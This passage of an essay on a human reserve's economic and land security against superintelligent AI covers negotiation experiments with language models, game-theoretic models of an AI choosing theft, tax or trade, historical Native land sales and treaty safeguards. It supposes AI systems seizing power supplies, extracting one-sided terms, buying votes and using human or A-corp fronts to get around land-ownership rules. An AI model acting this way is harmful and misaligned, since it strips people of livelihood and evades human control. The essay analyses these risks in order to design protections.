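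Salib and Goldstein argue that the outcome depends on what the AI is short of. An AI system that is short of computer chips may gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live, and saving its chips for better uses. If it is short of energy, which people do need, it would rather do the work itself, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the power supply and let people starve. An AI that keeps a promise not to seize the power supply can still decline to trade.

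### Experiments with stronger and weaker negotiators

Researchers have begun to measure how much a better AI negotiator is worth. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses, for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The researchers then compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. Weak models buying from a strong one paid between 1% and 2% more than a strong buyer did. Weak models selling to a strong one took in 9.5% less on average than a strong seller did, and the worst took in 14% less.

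Within one family of models, the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Some weaker buyers also revealed early on that they had a generous budget, despite instructions to avoid this. The seller then steered the price towards that budget, sometimes above the retail price.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 and a Claude model to trade real belongings on their behalf in an office market. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

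The people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fair, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. These were colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls for fun, and people might examine the price of a medicine more carefully. Still, an inspector who relied on complaints would have found nothing wrong in that market.

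However, better information does not always win a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some AI agents what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely decided the outcome. This is a weakness in particular models, and it would be unwise to count on a superintelligence having it.

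A treaty rule that made AI systems submit bare offers on a form, with no chance to charm or pressure anyone, might do little to make bargaining more equal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a test of roughly this in simulated supply chains. Without free conversation, the buyers' share of the gain fell from 51.4% to 45.9% for one of Google's Gemini models and from 53.9% to 50.2% for another. The share did not detectably change for five other models, and the main differences between models remained.

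All these experiments measure gaps between models from roughly the same period. A superintelligence would presumably outclass a human negotiator by much more. But even a brilliant negotiator can't honestly persuade a well-informed seller to accept less than the seller can get elsewhere, so I expect the seller's alternatives to matter more than negotiating skill.

### Horses and ants

All of this assumes humans have something to sell. Yudkowsky has objected that comparative advantage did not keep horses from being sent to the glue factory once cars arrived. The US horse population fell from around 20 million in the 1910s to under 5 million by 1960.

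But horses never traded with anyone. They owned neither themselves nor their pasture, and an owner with no work for a horse could stop feeding it. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that each side can refuse a deal and live on what it produces itself. People who keep their land can do that. In the example, if every AI system stops buying, they still get a unit of food for an hour's work, so they are poorer than with trade but can survive.

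Someone who owns no land and lives on wages is closer to the horse. Comparative advantage shows who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. Trade could even make such people worse off. If farmers can sell food to AI systems for 9 designs, a family in the city has to match that price. So the land protects humanity as a whole, but humans would still have to share the proceeds among themselves.

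The other common objection is that humans don't trade with ants. One reply is that the obstacle is language. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3 in sugar, and they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for less than a human cleaner charges, but nobody can explain the job to them. AI systems can talk to people, so that obstacle would not apply.

The objection has a stronger version. If a cheap machine cleaned floors better than ants, nobody would hire the ants, however well they talked, and a superintelligence could probably build a machine that beats humans at any job. Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They imagine an AI system obsessed with finding prime numbers that gives humans vaccine formulas in exchange for looking after its servers, because its own time is too valuable. On a reserved Earth, however, most of the servers would be somewhere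 else, so the promise to keep machines off the planet would also remove many of the jobs that people might have done for them.

Both objections are much weaker as predictions of extinction if humans keep their land. Ants suffer mostly when people want the ground they live on. But a reserve might still have little to sell while wanting medicines from outside. Its people would then be tempted to pay with things AI systems cannot make, such as land and legal consent.

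### Thompson's four cases

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) describes a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants something they own, such as the zinc it needs to make paperclips. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, weakens the humans' position step by step and works out what the AI would do.

At first, humans can punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's computing power. The AI would rather steal than trade, but it would rather trade than be punished, so it trades whenever it expects humans to punish theft. Humans will punish a theft only if it would harm them more than carrying out the punishment would, so small thefts may go unpunished.

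Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals in neighbouring areas, and people can move part of their production to a rival. If the AI takes everything, it gets a large amount, S, once, and a small amount, s, in each later period, because people have left. If it skims, it gets a middling amount, T, in every period. Let δ be the value today of one unit that arrives a period later. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that the AI skims when

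δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra the AI system could take today, and the left side is what it would lose in every later period by driving people away. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so δ must be at least 0.5. For an AI system with a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28.

Thompson then considers an AI with no rivals, which leaves people nowhere else to go. The same condition applies, because people who have lost everything stop producing much. The AI therefore takes a regular share, which Thompson calls a tax, and leaves people enough to keep working. It never trades, because it can take the zinc as tax without paying for it. It might provide healthcare and education if they raised output. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that making AI systems short-sighted for safety's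 sake could make them more predatory.

In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so the humans produce just enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may pay in advance for more. It pays when β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of trade to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and β is its discount factor for the wait until delivery. If trade is worth 5 and ignoring humans is worth 3, β must be at least 0.6. If the AI is less patient than that, it ignores the humans and they stay poor.

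Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and humans who have no sanctions and no way out. The argument depends on people producing something the AI wants. Thompson relies on comparative advantage for this assumption, so the objection about cheap machines applies here too.

### A tax without theft

AI systems that keep a territorial promise can't seize zinc on Earth, but if they are the only buyer, they can achieve much the same result by setting a low price. If an AI values some food at 10 designs and pays only 1.1 designs for it, it keeps 89% of the value, as if it had paid in full and then collected an 89% tax. A sole seller of medicines can charge a markup, and whoever controls the routes off the planet can charge a toll.

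One large difference between trade and taxation is that people can refuse to buy or sell. A tax can leave them worse off than if the AI had never existed. Being able to refuse a trade protects them from that, but only as long as they can live on their own.

Under Thompson's condition, a powerful AI system's patience protects the people it trades with only if they can go elsewhere. Let S be the AI's income from driving the hardest bargain it can, T its income from a moderate price, and s what it still gets after people have found other suppliers and customers. With S at 10, T at 6 and s at 2, an AI system with a δ of 0.5 or more charges the moderate price. If people have fewer alternatives and s is 5, δ must be at least 0.8. If s is 6, an AI system that discounts the future at all has no reason to be moderate.

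### Whether trade keeps the peace

Salib and Goldstein give the main argument against limiting the reserve's trade with AI systems to a minimum. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, because they think these rights would make war between humans and AI less likely.

In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

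However, courts can enforce small contracts. If each small trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, which would have ended the trading. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they are about relations between groups of humans, not between humans and a superintelligence.

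Salib and Goldstein also leave discounting out of their arithmetic and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades. That holds only if the trades are frequent. Suppose each side values next year's gains 5% less than this year's. A thousand trades a year, continuing for ever, are then worth about 58,000 today. Ten a year are worth less than 600, and an attack would be worth more. On these numbers, keeping the peace would take about 86 trades a year.

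For a reserve whose promise already holds, the argument is a reason to let AI systems gain something from keeping it, but it doesn't show that humans would get good terms. Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides get 3 from each trade. If the AI got 4.9 and the humans 1.1, the humans would need 4,546 trades to do better than by attacking, but peace could still hold with enough trade. Property rights would also let AI systems build up wealth indefinitely. Salib and Goldstein would deny them a right to reproduce or improve themselves, but humans could hardly enforce that limit in the asteroid belt.

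### How a richer reserve can lose ground

The human share of the world's wealth can shrink to almost nothing even if human property is secure. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a dual economy in which AI systems respect what humans own and both groups keep investing. The AI systems come to own nearly all the physical capital, meaning the machines, computers and buildings used in production. Growth speeds up, but the AI systems capture the extra growth. Inequality among humans may rise at first and then fall.

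Growiec and colleagues warn that two such economies on a finite planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals. In a footnote, they make an exception for an AI economy that operates entirely in space, which is what a reserved Earth is meant to create.

If the reserve and the outside economy start at the same size, and the reserve grows by 3% a year while the outside economy grows by 30%, the outside economy will be about ten times as large as the reserve after ten years.

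| Years | Reserve | Outside economy | Reserve's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 13.8 | 9% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 190 | 0.9% |

The growth rates are invented, and the timing depends heavily on them. If the outside economy grew by 5% a year instead of 30%, the reserve's share would take about 240 years to fall to 1%.

After 20 years at the faster rate, the reserve is 1.8 times as rich as when it started. Its loss is relative, because it has much less than its neighbour. An absolute loss would mean that its people could afford less than before. For many goods, such as bread, a neighbour's wealth doesn't raise the price.

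A relative loss can become an absolute one when outsiders bid for things that people in the reserve need and that are in fixed supply, such as land. By year 20, AI systems could match the reserve's entire annual income by spending less than 1% of their own. If a promise let them spend freely inside the reserve, they could afford almost anything for sale there, and residents would be outbid even though they were richer on paper.

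### Remedies

In the earlier example, a single buyer pays 1.1 designs for food worth 10 to it. The easiest remedy is a second buyer. A rival would offer 2, the first buyer would offer 3, and the bidding could continue until the price came close to 10. But copies of one system have little reason to outbid each other, and a few separate systems might agree on a low price before any regulator noticed. A promise could at least ban exclusive contracts, forbid AI systems to coordinate their bids, and count all copies of a system as one buyer.

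If there is only one buyer, humans can respond by selling together. A marketing board that controlled all the reserve's food exports could refuse any offer below 6. Thompson's credit case relies on this kind of unity, because humanity in the model is a single player that can decide to produce less. Real farmers would be tempted to sell privately at 5 while everyone else held out, so the board would have to police its members. It would also give the AI a single committee to win over.

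A legal minimum price doesn't need farmers to hold out together. A floor of 5 designs would give humans 4 of the 9 designs gained on each unit of food. But only the AI knows its own costs. If a better machine lets it grow food for 4 designs, a floor of 5 ends the trade. The AI could also meet the floor by supplying worse designs. Requiring AI systems to pay humans at least what they pay each other avoids guessing at costs, but it works only for goods that AI systems buy from each other.

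A tax on trade can work even when regulators know less. Suppose the reserve charges the buyer 3 designs for each unit of food. A single buyer then pays 1.1 to the farmer and 3 to the treasury. It still has reason to buy, because the total is far below the 10 designs the food is worth to it. Humans as a group get 3.1 of the 9 designs gained instead of 0.1. If many buyers were competing, the farmers would bear the tax and receive about 7 designs instead of 10, so a tax is most useful where competition has failed.

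These remedies improve the price of what crosses the boundary, but they do little about the growth gap. Growiec and colleagues find that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, especially computers and robots. A tax on the use of AI software would lose its effect, because software becomes so plentiful that it earns a vanishing share of income. They see more promise in universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital, or in a basic income paid for by taxing capital. Both policies reach only capital that humans own or can tax, so people in the reserve would not benefit from income that AI systems keep for themselves.

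People on a reserved Earth would therefore need to own part of the outside economy. Suppose they hold 5% of it from the start, earn 30% a year and reinvest everything. After 20 years their holding is worth 9.5 on the table's scale, more than five times the reserve's whole economy. If they spend a sixth of the returns each year, it is worth 4.3, which is still a great deal of money, but their share of the outside economy has fallen from 5% to 2.3%. They could not afford to buy the same stake in year 20, so the original settlement has to include it, while taxes and price rules can be settled later.

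Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings, because a few owners would otherwise end up with most of them. In a reserve, the holdings should also be non-transferable because AI systems could otherwise buy them back one household at a time.

Enforcement is the weak point, because no human court can reach an asteroid mine. A share in one is worth whatever the AI systems that run it choose to pay. Shareholders would have to hope Assadi is right that AI systems would protect idle owners for fear of becoming idle themselves one day. The dividend would also be one more supply that outsiders could stop. A drafter could borrow the idea of payment in advance from Thompson's credit case and require AI systems to keep five years of dividends in a fund on Earth, in goods that people there can use, for humans to draw on if payments stopped.

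## Controlling the sale of land and consent

People who have little else that AI systems want can still sell them land. The reserve can shrink even if every sale is lawful and every seller is pleased with the price. The United States bought much of its territory from Native nations under laws that were supposed to protect the sellers, and the documents show how those laws failed to prevent the loss of land.

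### Buying land from Native nations

British colonists had bought land from Native people for generations, often by cheating. The Crown responded with the *Royal Proclamation of 1763* (reproduced by Teaching American History), which cited "great frauds and abuses" and forbade private persons to buy land reserved to Native nations. Only the Crown could buy it, and only at a public meeting. The new United States kept the rule. Section 4 of the Nonintercourse Act of 1790 (official text on govinfo) made any sale of Native land invalid, whether to an individual or a state, unless it took place at a public treaty held under federal authority.

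In law, at least, this kept out the swindlers. It also left the sellers with one buyer, the government, which was supposed to check whether the sale was fair.

In January 1803, President Jefferson reported in *Thomas Jefferson's Confidential Letter to Congress* that Native nations were uneasy at how much land they had lost through voluntary sales, and that nearly all now refused to sell more on any terms. To change their minds, he proposed encouraging farming, which needs less land than hunting. He also proposed opening more government trading houses, which sold goods at cost, drove private traders out of business and gave people more things to want.

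About six weeks later, Jefferson described a further use for the trading houses in a private letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory. In *To Governor William H. Harrison Washington, February 27, 1803*, he wrote that he would be glad to see influential people run into debt there, because people who could not pay their debts became "willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". He suggested that Harrison send someone to stay in one leader's village, as if on other business, and bring up a sale in conversation. He had heard that only one chief of the Peorias was left, and thought it best to buy the whole nation's claim by making that man comfortable for life. He told Harrison to keep the letter secret, especially from the people it described.

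Jefferson thought this policy humane and hoped that Native people would become citizens. But he also wrote in the letter that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", so the two sides never bargained as equals. The French were about to occupy New Orleans, and he expected that hope of French protection would make the nations less willing to sell even before the French arrived, so he wanted to buy at once.

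### The Choctaw debt

In the treaty of 1805, the Choctaws sold land to the United States to pay a debt to Panton, Leslie & Company, a firm of Scottish merchants in Spanish Florida. The firm's claim against them was $46,000, according to American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805*. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Panton, Leslie & Company* puts the firm's claims on all the south-eastern nations at more than $200,000 by 1800. It describes how a nation would cede land to the United States for cash, pay the cash to the firm and have its debts cancelled. The firm had wanted the nations to cede land to it directly, but the government would not allow that and bought the land itself.

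The Choctaws did bargain. They offered land in two places, but the government declined both because it wanted the bank of the Mississippi. Their chiefs would not give up the river and offered a strip along their southern border instead. Under *A Treaty of Limits*, signed on 16 November 1805, the United States paid $50,500, of which $48,000 covered merchants' debts and damage to livestock and other property, and $2,500 went to an interpreter, John Pitchlynn. The Choctaws also got $3,000 worth of goods a year.

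The strip covered nearly six million acres (4,374,244 in Mississippi and 1,612,800 in Alabama), although the same local history also gives a round figure of five million. Either way, the lump sum came to about a cent an acre. Jefferson disliked the location and held the treaty back for two years, until a dispute with Spain made the border land useful. He told the Senate in his *Special Message* of January 1808 that he preferred to leave sales to "the pressure of their own convenience".

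This sale met the requirements of the 1790 act. A private firm had made the loans, so the sale shows that the buyer and the lender can be different parties, but it doesn't prove that Jefferson's plan for the trading houses worked. A promise that stopped AI systems from lending against land therefore wouldn't cover a case where a human bank lends the money and an AI company later offers to pay off the loan.

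Something similar had happened to the Chickasaws that July. According to Chickasaw.tv's *A deal struck with the federal government*, two leaders told the United States that they had no land to sell. A federal agent then found, or revealed, that members of the nation owed traders more than $20,000. The government paid the debts and got 2.25 million acres.

### What allotment took

For most of the nineteenth century, anyone buying Native land had to deal with a whole nation. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, broke reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a household. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and counties could not tax it. Any land left after everyone had a plot counted as surplus. FEMA's training page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* gives 138 million acres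 of Native land in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy, a loss of 90 million acres. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at more than 86 million.

Most of this land was not sold in the ordinary sense. *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* attributes 60 million acres of the loss to surplus land. Congress had created this surplus by deciding how much land a family needed. Tribes ceded 38 million of those acres, and the government opened the other 22 million to homesteaders and was obliged to pay the tribes as settlers arrived.

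*The Legacy of Allotment on Contemporary Native Agriculture* estimates that about another 26 million acres left Native ownership through sales of inherited plots and fee patents. A fee patent was a deed that ended the trust, so the owner could sell or mortgage the plot and the county could tax it. These acres include willing sales, forced losses and frauds, and the totals do not separate them.

*I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) reports that the federal Indian Office issued more than 32,000 fee patents covering 4.2 million acres between 1906 and 1920, and forced about 10,000 of them on people who had not agreed. If the forced plots were of average size, they covered about 1.3 million acres. Their owners then owed land tax every year, and many mortgaged the land to pay it, fell behind on payments and lost the land. A land register would have shown an ordinary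 sale when Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, sold hers, but in a 1928 statement signed with her thumbprint she explained, "We didn't have the money so had to sell our land."

Two officials at the Otoe agency also committed plain fraud. They worked with a land dealer to get about two dozen people to apply for patents, filled in the forms, vouched that the applicants were competent to manage land, and charged them for the service.

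### Where the comparison fails

The largest losses happened because one people's legislature could rewrite another people's property law. AI systems that keep a territorial promise do not have that power over humans unless they first gain control of a human legislature, so the 60 million surplus acres are a poor guide to what purchase alone can do. The Choctaw and Chickasaw treaties are a better guide, but the buyer still had an army and a growing population that needed farms, whereas AI systems might want very little land.

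Other differences make the reserve's position worse. Jefferson's government had limited money, and its agents were no cleverer than the chiefs they dealt with. The chiefs could also hope for help from France or Spain, whereas people on a reserved Earth could turn only to other AI systems.

If AI systems bid up the price of land and a county taxes land at its market price, owners who never wanted to sell may have to because they can't afford the tax. The treaty's drafters can prevent this by requiring counties to tax a farm on what it earns from farming.

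### Why willing sellers can all lose

Suppose 100 people each own a plot in a valley, and an AI company offers each of them a price that leaves the seller better off by 1. Each sale also costs every other owner 0.2, perhaps because the village school loses a family and the new owner has no interest in mending the road. Whatever the others do, an owner who sells is 1 better off than one who holds out. All 100 therefore sell. Each has gained 1 and suffered from 99 other sales:

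1 − 99 × 0.2 = −18.8.

Each owner ends 18.8 worse off than if nobody had sold, and the valley loses 1,880 in total. This can happen without the company lying to or threatening anyone. Advice wouldn't help, because each owner can work out the result in advance and would still do better by selling. Even a tiny side effect is enough, since 100 owners all lose whenever each sale costs each of the others more than about 0.01.

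In a real valley, the harm would add up less evenly. The first ten sales might not harm the neighbours at all, but the fortieth might force the school to close. That would make the problem harder to spot, because early sellers would be right to say they had done no harm, and later sellers could cite their example.

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed used a similar case in 1972 to explain why the law might make some property inalienable, meaning that even a willing owner may not transfer it. In their example, a landowner wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours would pay the owner to refuse, but there are many of them, and each would rather let the others pay. Since they can't organise a payment, a ban on the sale may leave everyone better off.

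### What the outside economy could afford

AI systems could also afford to make such offers everywhere. Suppose all the land in the reserve is initially worth 100, and the outside economy earns 100 in year 0, grows by 30% a year and spends 1% of its income on land. Its annual land budget is then 1.3ᵗ in year t. The budget first exceeds the land's entire initial value in year 18, when it reaches 112.

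It would not have to wait that long. If it bought some land each year at the original price, it would own 98% by the end of year 12 and the rest during year 13.

The price of land would rise, because owners who expect the bids will ask for more. The table shows what happens if the price rises steadily and owners always sell at the going rate.

| Yearly rise in land prices | Year when one budget could buy all the land | Year when purchases add up to all the land |
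|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 13 |
| 10% | 28 | 17 |
| 20% | 58 | 27 |
| 30% | Never | 99 |

Even if prices rise as fast as the outside economy grows, the budget buys 1% of the land every year, and all of it is sold in a century. Rising prices mainly affect how rich the sellers become. They also give owners a reason to wait, which slows the buying, and they hurt renters.

The calculation assumes that AI systems would want land enough to spend 1% of their income on it, which they may not. It also assumes that every owner will sell at some price. Some won't, just as the Choctaw chiefs would not give up the river. Still, high land prices would be a weak defence for a reserve against a buyer whose income doubles in less than three years.

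### Buying agreement

If the valley's owners must decide together, they have a chance of refusing. How much the company must pay then depends on whose agreement it needs. Suppose it keeps its original offers and raises them just enough to win over the people who decide, all of whom own land and care only about money.

| Who decides on selling the whole valley | Least the company must add | Loss left with the owners |
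|---|---|---|
| Each owner separately | Nothing | 1,880 |
| All 100 owners, unanimously | Just over 1,880 | None |
| Any 51 owners | Just over 959 | About 921 |
| One leader | Just over 18.8 | About 1,861 |

A company buying land from 100 owners pays for all the harm it does only when every owner has to consent. If one leader decides for them all, the company can cover that leader's losses and ignore those of the other 99 owners.

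The treaties of 1805 include payments of this kind. The Choctaw treaty gave each of three chiefs $500 for past services, plus $150 a year while in office, a twentieth of what the whole nation received each year. It also gave $2,500 to Pitchlynn, the buyer's interpreter, and set aside 5,120 acres for the two daughters that Samuel Mitchell, a US agent, had with a Choctaw woman named Molly. TNGenWeb's *Treaty with the Chickasaw, 1805* records a payment of $1,000 to George Colbert, one of the leaders who had said there was no land to sell.

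The treaties list these payments openly, and according to the Chickasaw text, the nation requested them. They may have been fair rewards for real work. But publishing the payments did not stop the sales. A promise about the reserve should therefore go beyond disclosure and forbid AI systems to pay anyone who negotiates a sale, interprets during the talks or votes on it, or that person's family, for some years before and after the sale.

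Requiring a majority does not solve the problem, because a buyer can get a majority for almost nothing. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó published the basic method in 2007. In the valley, the company could promise each owner 0.1 for voting yes, or 20 if that owner's vote turns out to be decisive. Each owner is then better off voting yes in either case, since a decisive yes vote loses the owner 18.8 from the sale but earns 20, and any other yes vote earns 0.1 without changing the result. All 100 owners therefore vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive, and the company pays 10 in total for a decision that costs the owners 1,880.

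This version fails under a secret ballot, because the company can't tell whom to pay. The promise could also require the company to offer every owner the same amount however they vote. To win 51 votes, it would then have to offer more than 18.8 to each of the 100 owners, and the price of a majority would go back up to 1,880.

Buyers can also choose whom to treat as the seller. Jefferson planned to complete his dealings with the Kaskaskias while keeping their neighbours friendly, before raising the neighbours' claims to the same land. An AI company could do this with a river basin by starting with the province that has the weakest claim and the largest debts. Preventing this would require giving every group that uses the river a vote before any of them signs.

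AI systems could also pay to have the rules changed. In Tegmark's example the parents of a sick child campaigned to change the law, and an AI company could pay for such a change. By year 18 the outside economy in the earlier calculation earns about 11,200 a year. For under 3% of one year's income, it could offer landowners three times the original value of all their land in return for amending the promise. A long delay would help, such as requiring two votes 15 years apart, because people who take the money at the first vote could not guarantee the result of the second. Because the AI systems are parties to the promise, it can also forbid them to offer anything in exchange for an amendment. How far they may argue for an amendment is a question about persuasion.

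### Free, prior and informed consent

Informed consent in medicine protects individual patients. For groups, international law has free, prior and informed consent, the standard for decisions that affect an indigenous people's land. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 2007 in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The declaration forbids relocating a people without this consent and requires states to seek it before approving projects such as mines on the people's territory.

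"Free" means without pressure or manipulation. "Prior" means early enough that a refusal can still stop the project. "Informed" means people know the project's size, duration and likely effects, and whether it is reversible. The people decide through representatives and procedures of their own choosing, so an outsider may not pick a friendly chief and treat the chief's signature as consent.

The Choctaw sale would have failed this standard because creditors were pressing the sellers for payment and Jefferson took care to keep his plans from Native people. The sale would have done better on timing, because the commissioners held talks in June, five months before the treaty.

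The declaration is not a binding treaty, and governments disagree about whether a people can stop a project by refusing consent or only has the right to be asked in good faith. A promise about the reserve needs to settle this, and a right to refuse is much easier to check than a duty of good faith. The promise must also define "the people" whose consent is needed, because a village might agree to a lease that affects a city downstream, and a treaty amendment affects everyone on Earth.

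The treaty should also define consent. Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their fee patents from 1916 and would not pay the tax. In *United States v. Benewah County* (1923), an appeals court largely accepted their argument that freedom from tax was a property right the government could not remove without consent. Thousands of other owners might have benefited. But McMillen shows that Indian Affairs commissioner Charles Burke treated anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land as having waived their rights. This left people who had done what officials told them with little hope of getting anything back.

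Under Burke's rule, owners had to prove that they had objected. The promise should instead put the burden on the buyer, who would have to show a record of the owner's decision to sell. Owners should also be able to cancel within a few years of the sale by returning the price. They will often have spent the money by then, so a public fund would need to back the right to cancel.

### Choosing a rule for sales

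Calabresi and Melamed compared inalienability with two other ways of protecting what people own. Under a property rule, nobody can take a thing unless the owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without the owner's agreement by paying what a court says it is worth. A liability rule would not protect the reserve, because AI systems could afford any price a court set, so the treaty should ban compulsory purchase on their behalf. An ordinary property rule would still let them buy land from owners who agree to sell, as in the valley.

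Inalienability need not mean a total ban, though. Susan Rose-Ackerman, another legal scholar, argued in 1985 that the law can separately restrict who may own a thing, what they may do with it, and whether they may sell it or only give it away. For land in the reserve, restricting who may own it is the most promising option. Owners could sell to any human but not to an AI system. They would still have a market and could move house, losing only the difference between an AI company's bid and the best human bid. That difference could be very large, and losing it would be hard on an owner who needed the money to care for a sick child.

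A collective veto would let a district make exceptions, such as the sale of a site for a hospital or a launch pad, under the voting rules above. Requiring unanimity would protect everybody but invite hold-outs. If the company values the valley at 3,000 and 1,880 would compensate everyone, any owner could refuse to sign unless they received a large part of the remaining 1,120. A two-thirds vote with equal payments is probably a reasonable compromise.

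Leases are a middle course, and how safe they are depends a good deal on their length. To someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, a 99-year lease is worth 99% of outright ownership, and a 20-year lease is worth 62%. An owner with that discount rate who has signed a 99-year lease would sell the right to get the land back for a little under 1% of the land's value. To an AI system that discounts at 1%, the same right is worth 37%. A patient buyer could therefore lease the land first and buy the ownership cheaply later. The promise should keep leases short, perhaps 20 years, forbid automatic renewal, and stop owners from selling the right to get their land back.

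### Whether a ban keeps owners poor

The main objection to all these limits is that land is worth less to its owners if they can't sell it. Reservations provide unusually good evidence on this because neighboring plots can have different rules. When Congress ended allotment in 1934, it kept the plots that were still in trust there indefinitely. Their owners' descendants still can't freely sell them, while the plot next door may have full title.

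Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite data to compare such neighbouring plots within areas two miles square, so that soil and slope were similar. A newer version by Dippel and colleagues finds that people were 13% more likely to have built on the saleable plots and cultivated 35% more land on them. The 2020 draft estimates that full title would add $973 to $4,765 per acre to a plot's value, or at least $156,000 for a 160-acre plot.

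The study traces the gap to three causes. Banks won't lend against land that they can't sell if the borrower defaults. Farmers can't join small plots into larger farms. And when an owner dies, the heirs inherit shares in the whole plot, so after a few generations dozens of people may have to agree before anyone can use it. Consolidating these shares is expensive. The Interior Department paid more than 123,000 people a total of $1.69 billion for shares equal to about 3 million acres.

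These harms are real, and a drafter who bans all sales would impose them on some humans to protect others. But the satellite data measure what happened on each plot, not who profited. Native farmers received only about 13% of farm revenue on 75 reservations in 2017, according to figures in *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*. A family that sold its plot in 1920 gains nothing from a good harvest there now. The 2020 draft also found that people used tribally owned land more than the trust plots, but less than land with full title. This comparison does not establish the cause, but it suggests that common ownership with a working government may do better than private ownership without the right to sell.

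Allowing sales between humans would deal with most of the three causes. A bank could lend to a farmer and, after a default, sell the farm to another human. Farmers could buy out their neighbours, and one heir could buy out the rest.

Leases can help too. Akee (2009), in *Checkerboards and Coase*, studied Palm Springs in California, where the government had assigned alternate square-mile blocks to the Agua Caliente tribe and to a non-Native owner. Limits on leasing, mortgages and sales held back building on the tribe's blocks. After the government eased the limits in 1959, the number and value of homes there caught up with those on the neighbouring blocks. The change covered sales as well as leases, so we can't tell from Palm Springs whether leasing alone would have been enough.

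### Human fronts and companies run by AI

If only humans may own land, an AI company that wants some will look for a human to own it on its behalf. It could lend a farmer the price of three neighbouring farms at no interest. In return, the farmer would follow the company's instructions about water and tenants, and sign an option to sell the land to anyone the company names. The land register would list the farmer as the owner and would not show the company's control.

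A company can play the same role, and the law may soon make this easy. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The human owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, and the company acts only when an AI system uses that certificate. They want this mainly so that courts can find someone to hold responsible when one of a million near-identical AI agents does harm. They note that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by an algorithm.

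An A-corp with one human shareholder would satisfy a rule that only humans may own land, even though an AI system would decide what to buy and which tenants to evict. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that such companies could speed up the loss of human control over the economy. They reply that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, and that people can tax A-corps and vote to keep them out of critical sectors. The reply is fair as far as profits are concerned, but tax revenue is less useful to a town whose only spring belongs to an A-corp. Land in the reserve is therefore a good candidate for a sector that voters could close to A-corps.

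Arbel and colleagues' proposal would also help a treaty drafter, because it includes a public registry of A-corps and a legal duty on businesses to ask AI agents for credentials before dealing with them. If the reserve had such a registry, its courts could refuse to recognise any land purchase made with an A-corp's certificate. AI systems would then have to buy land through ordinary companies. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors to be human, but a human director can take an AI system's advice on every decision and still comply.

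The rule therefore has to be based on control, which depends mostly on who supplied the money, who receives the income, and who can decide on a sale. If an AI system or someone it pays fills any of these roles, the purchase should count as the AI system's own. The promise should likewise forbid AI systems to acquire control of land through others. An AI system that keeps its promises would then stop using fronts, even if no inspector could find them. It might still dispute what counts as control, since even an honest mortgage lender has some control over a borrower.

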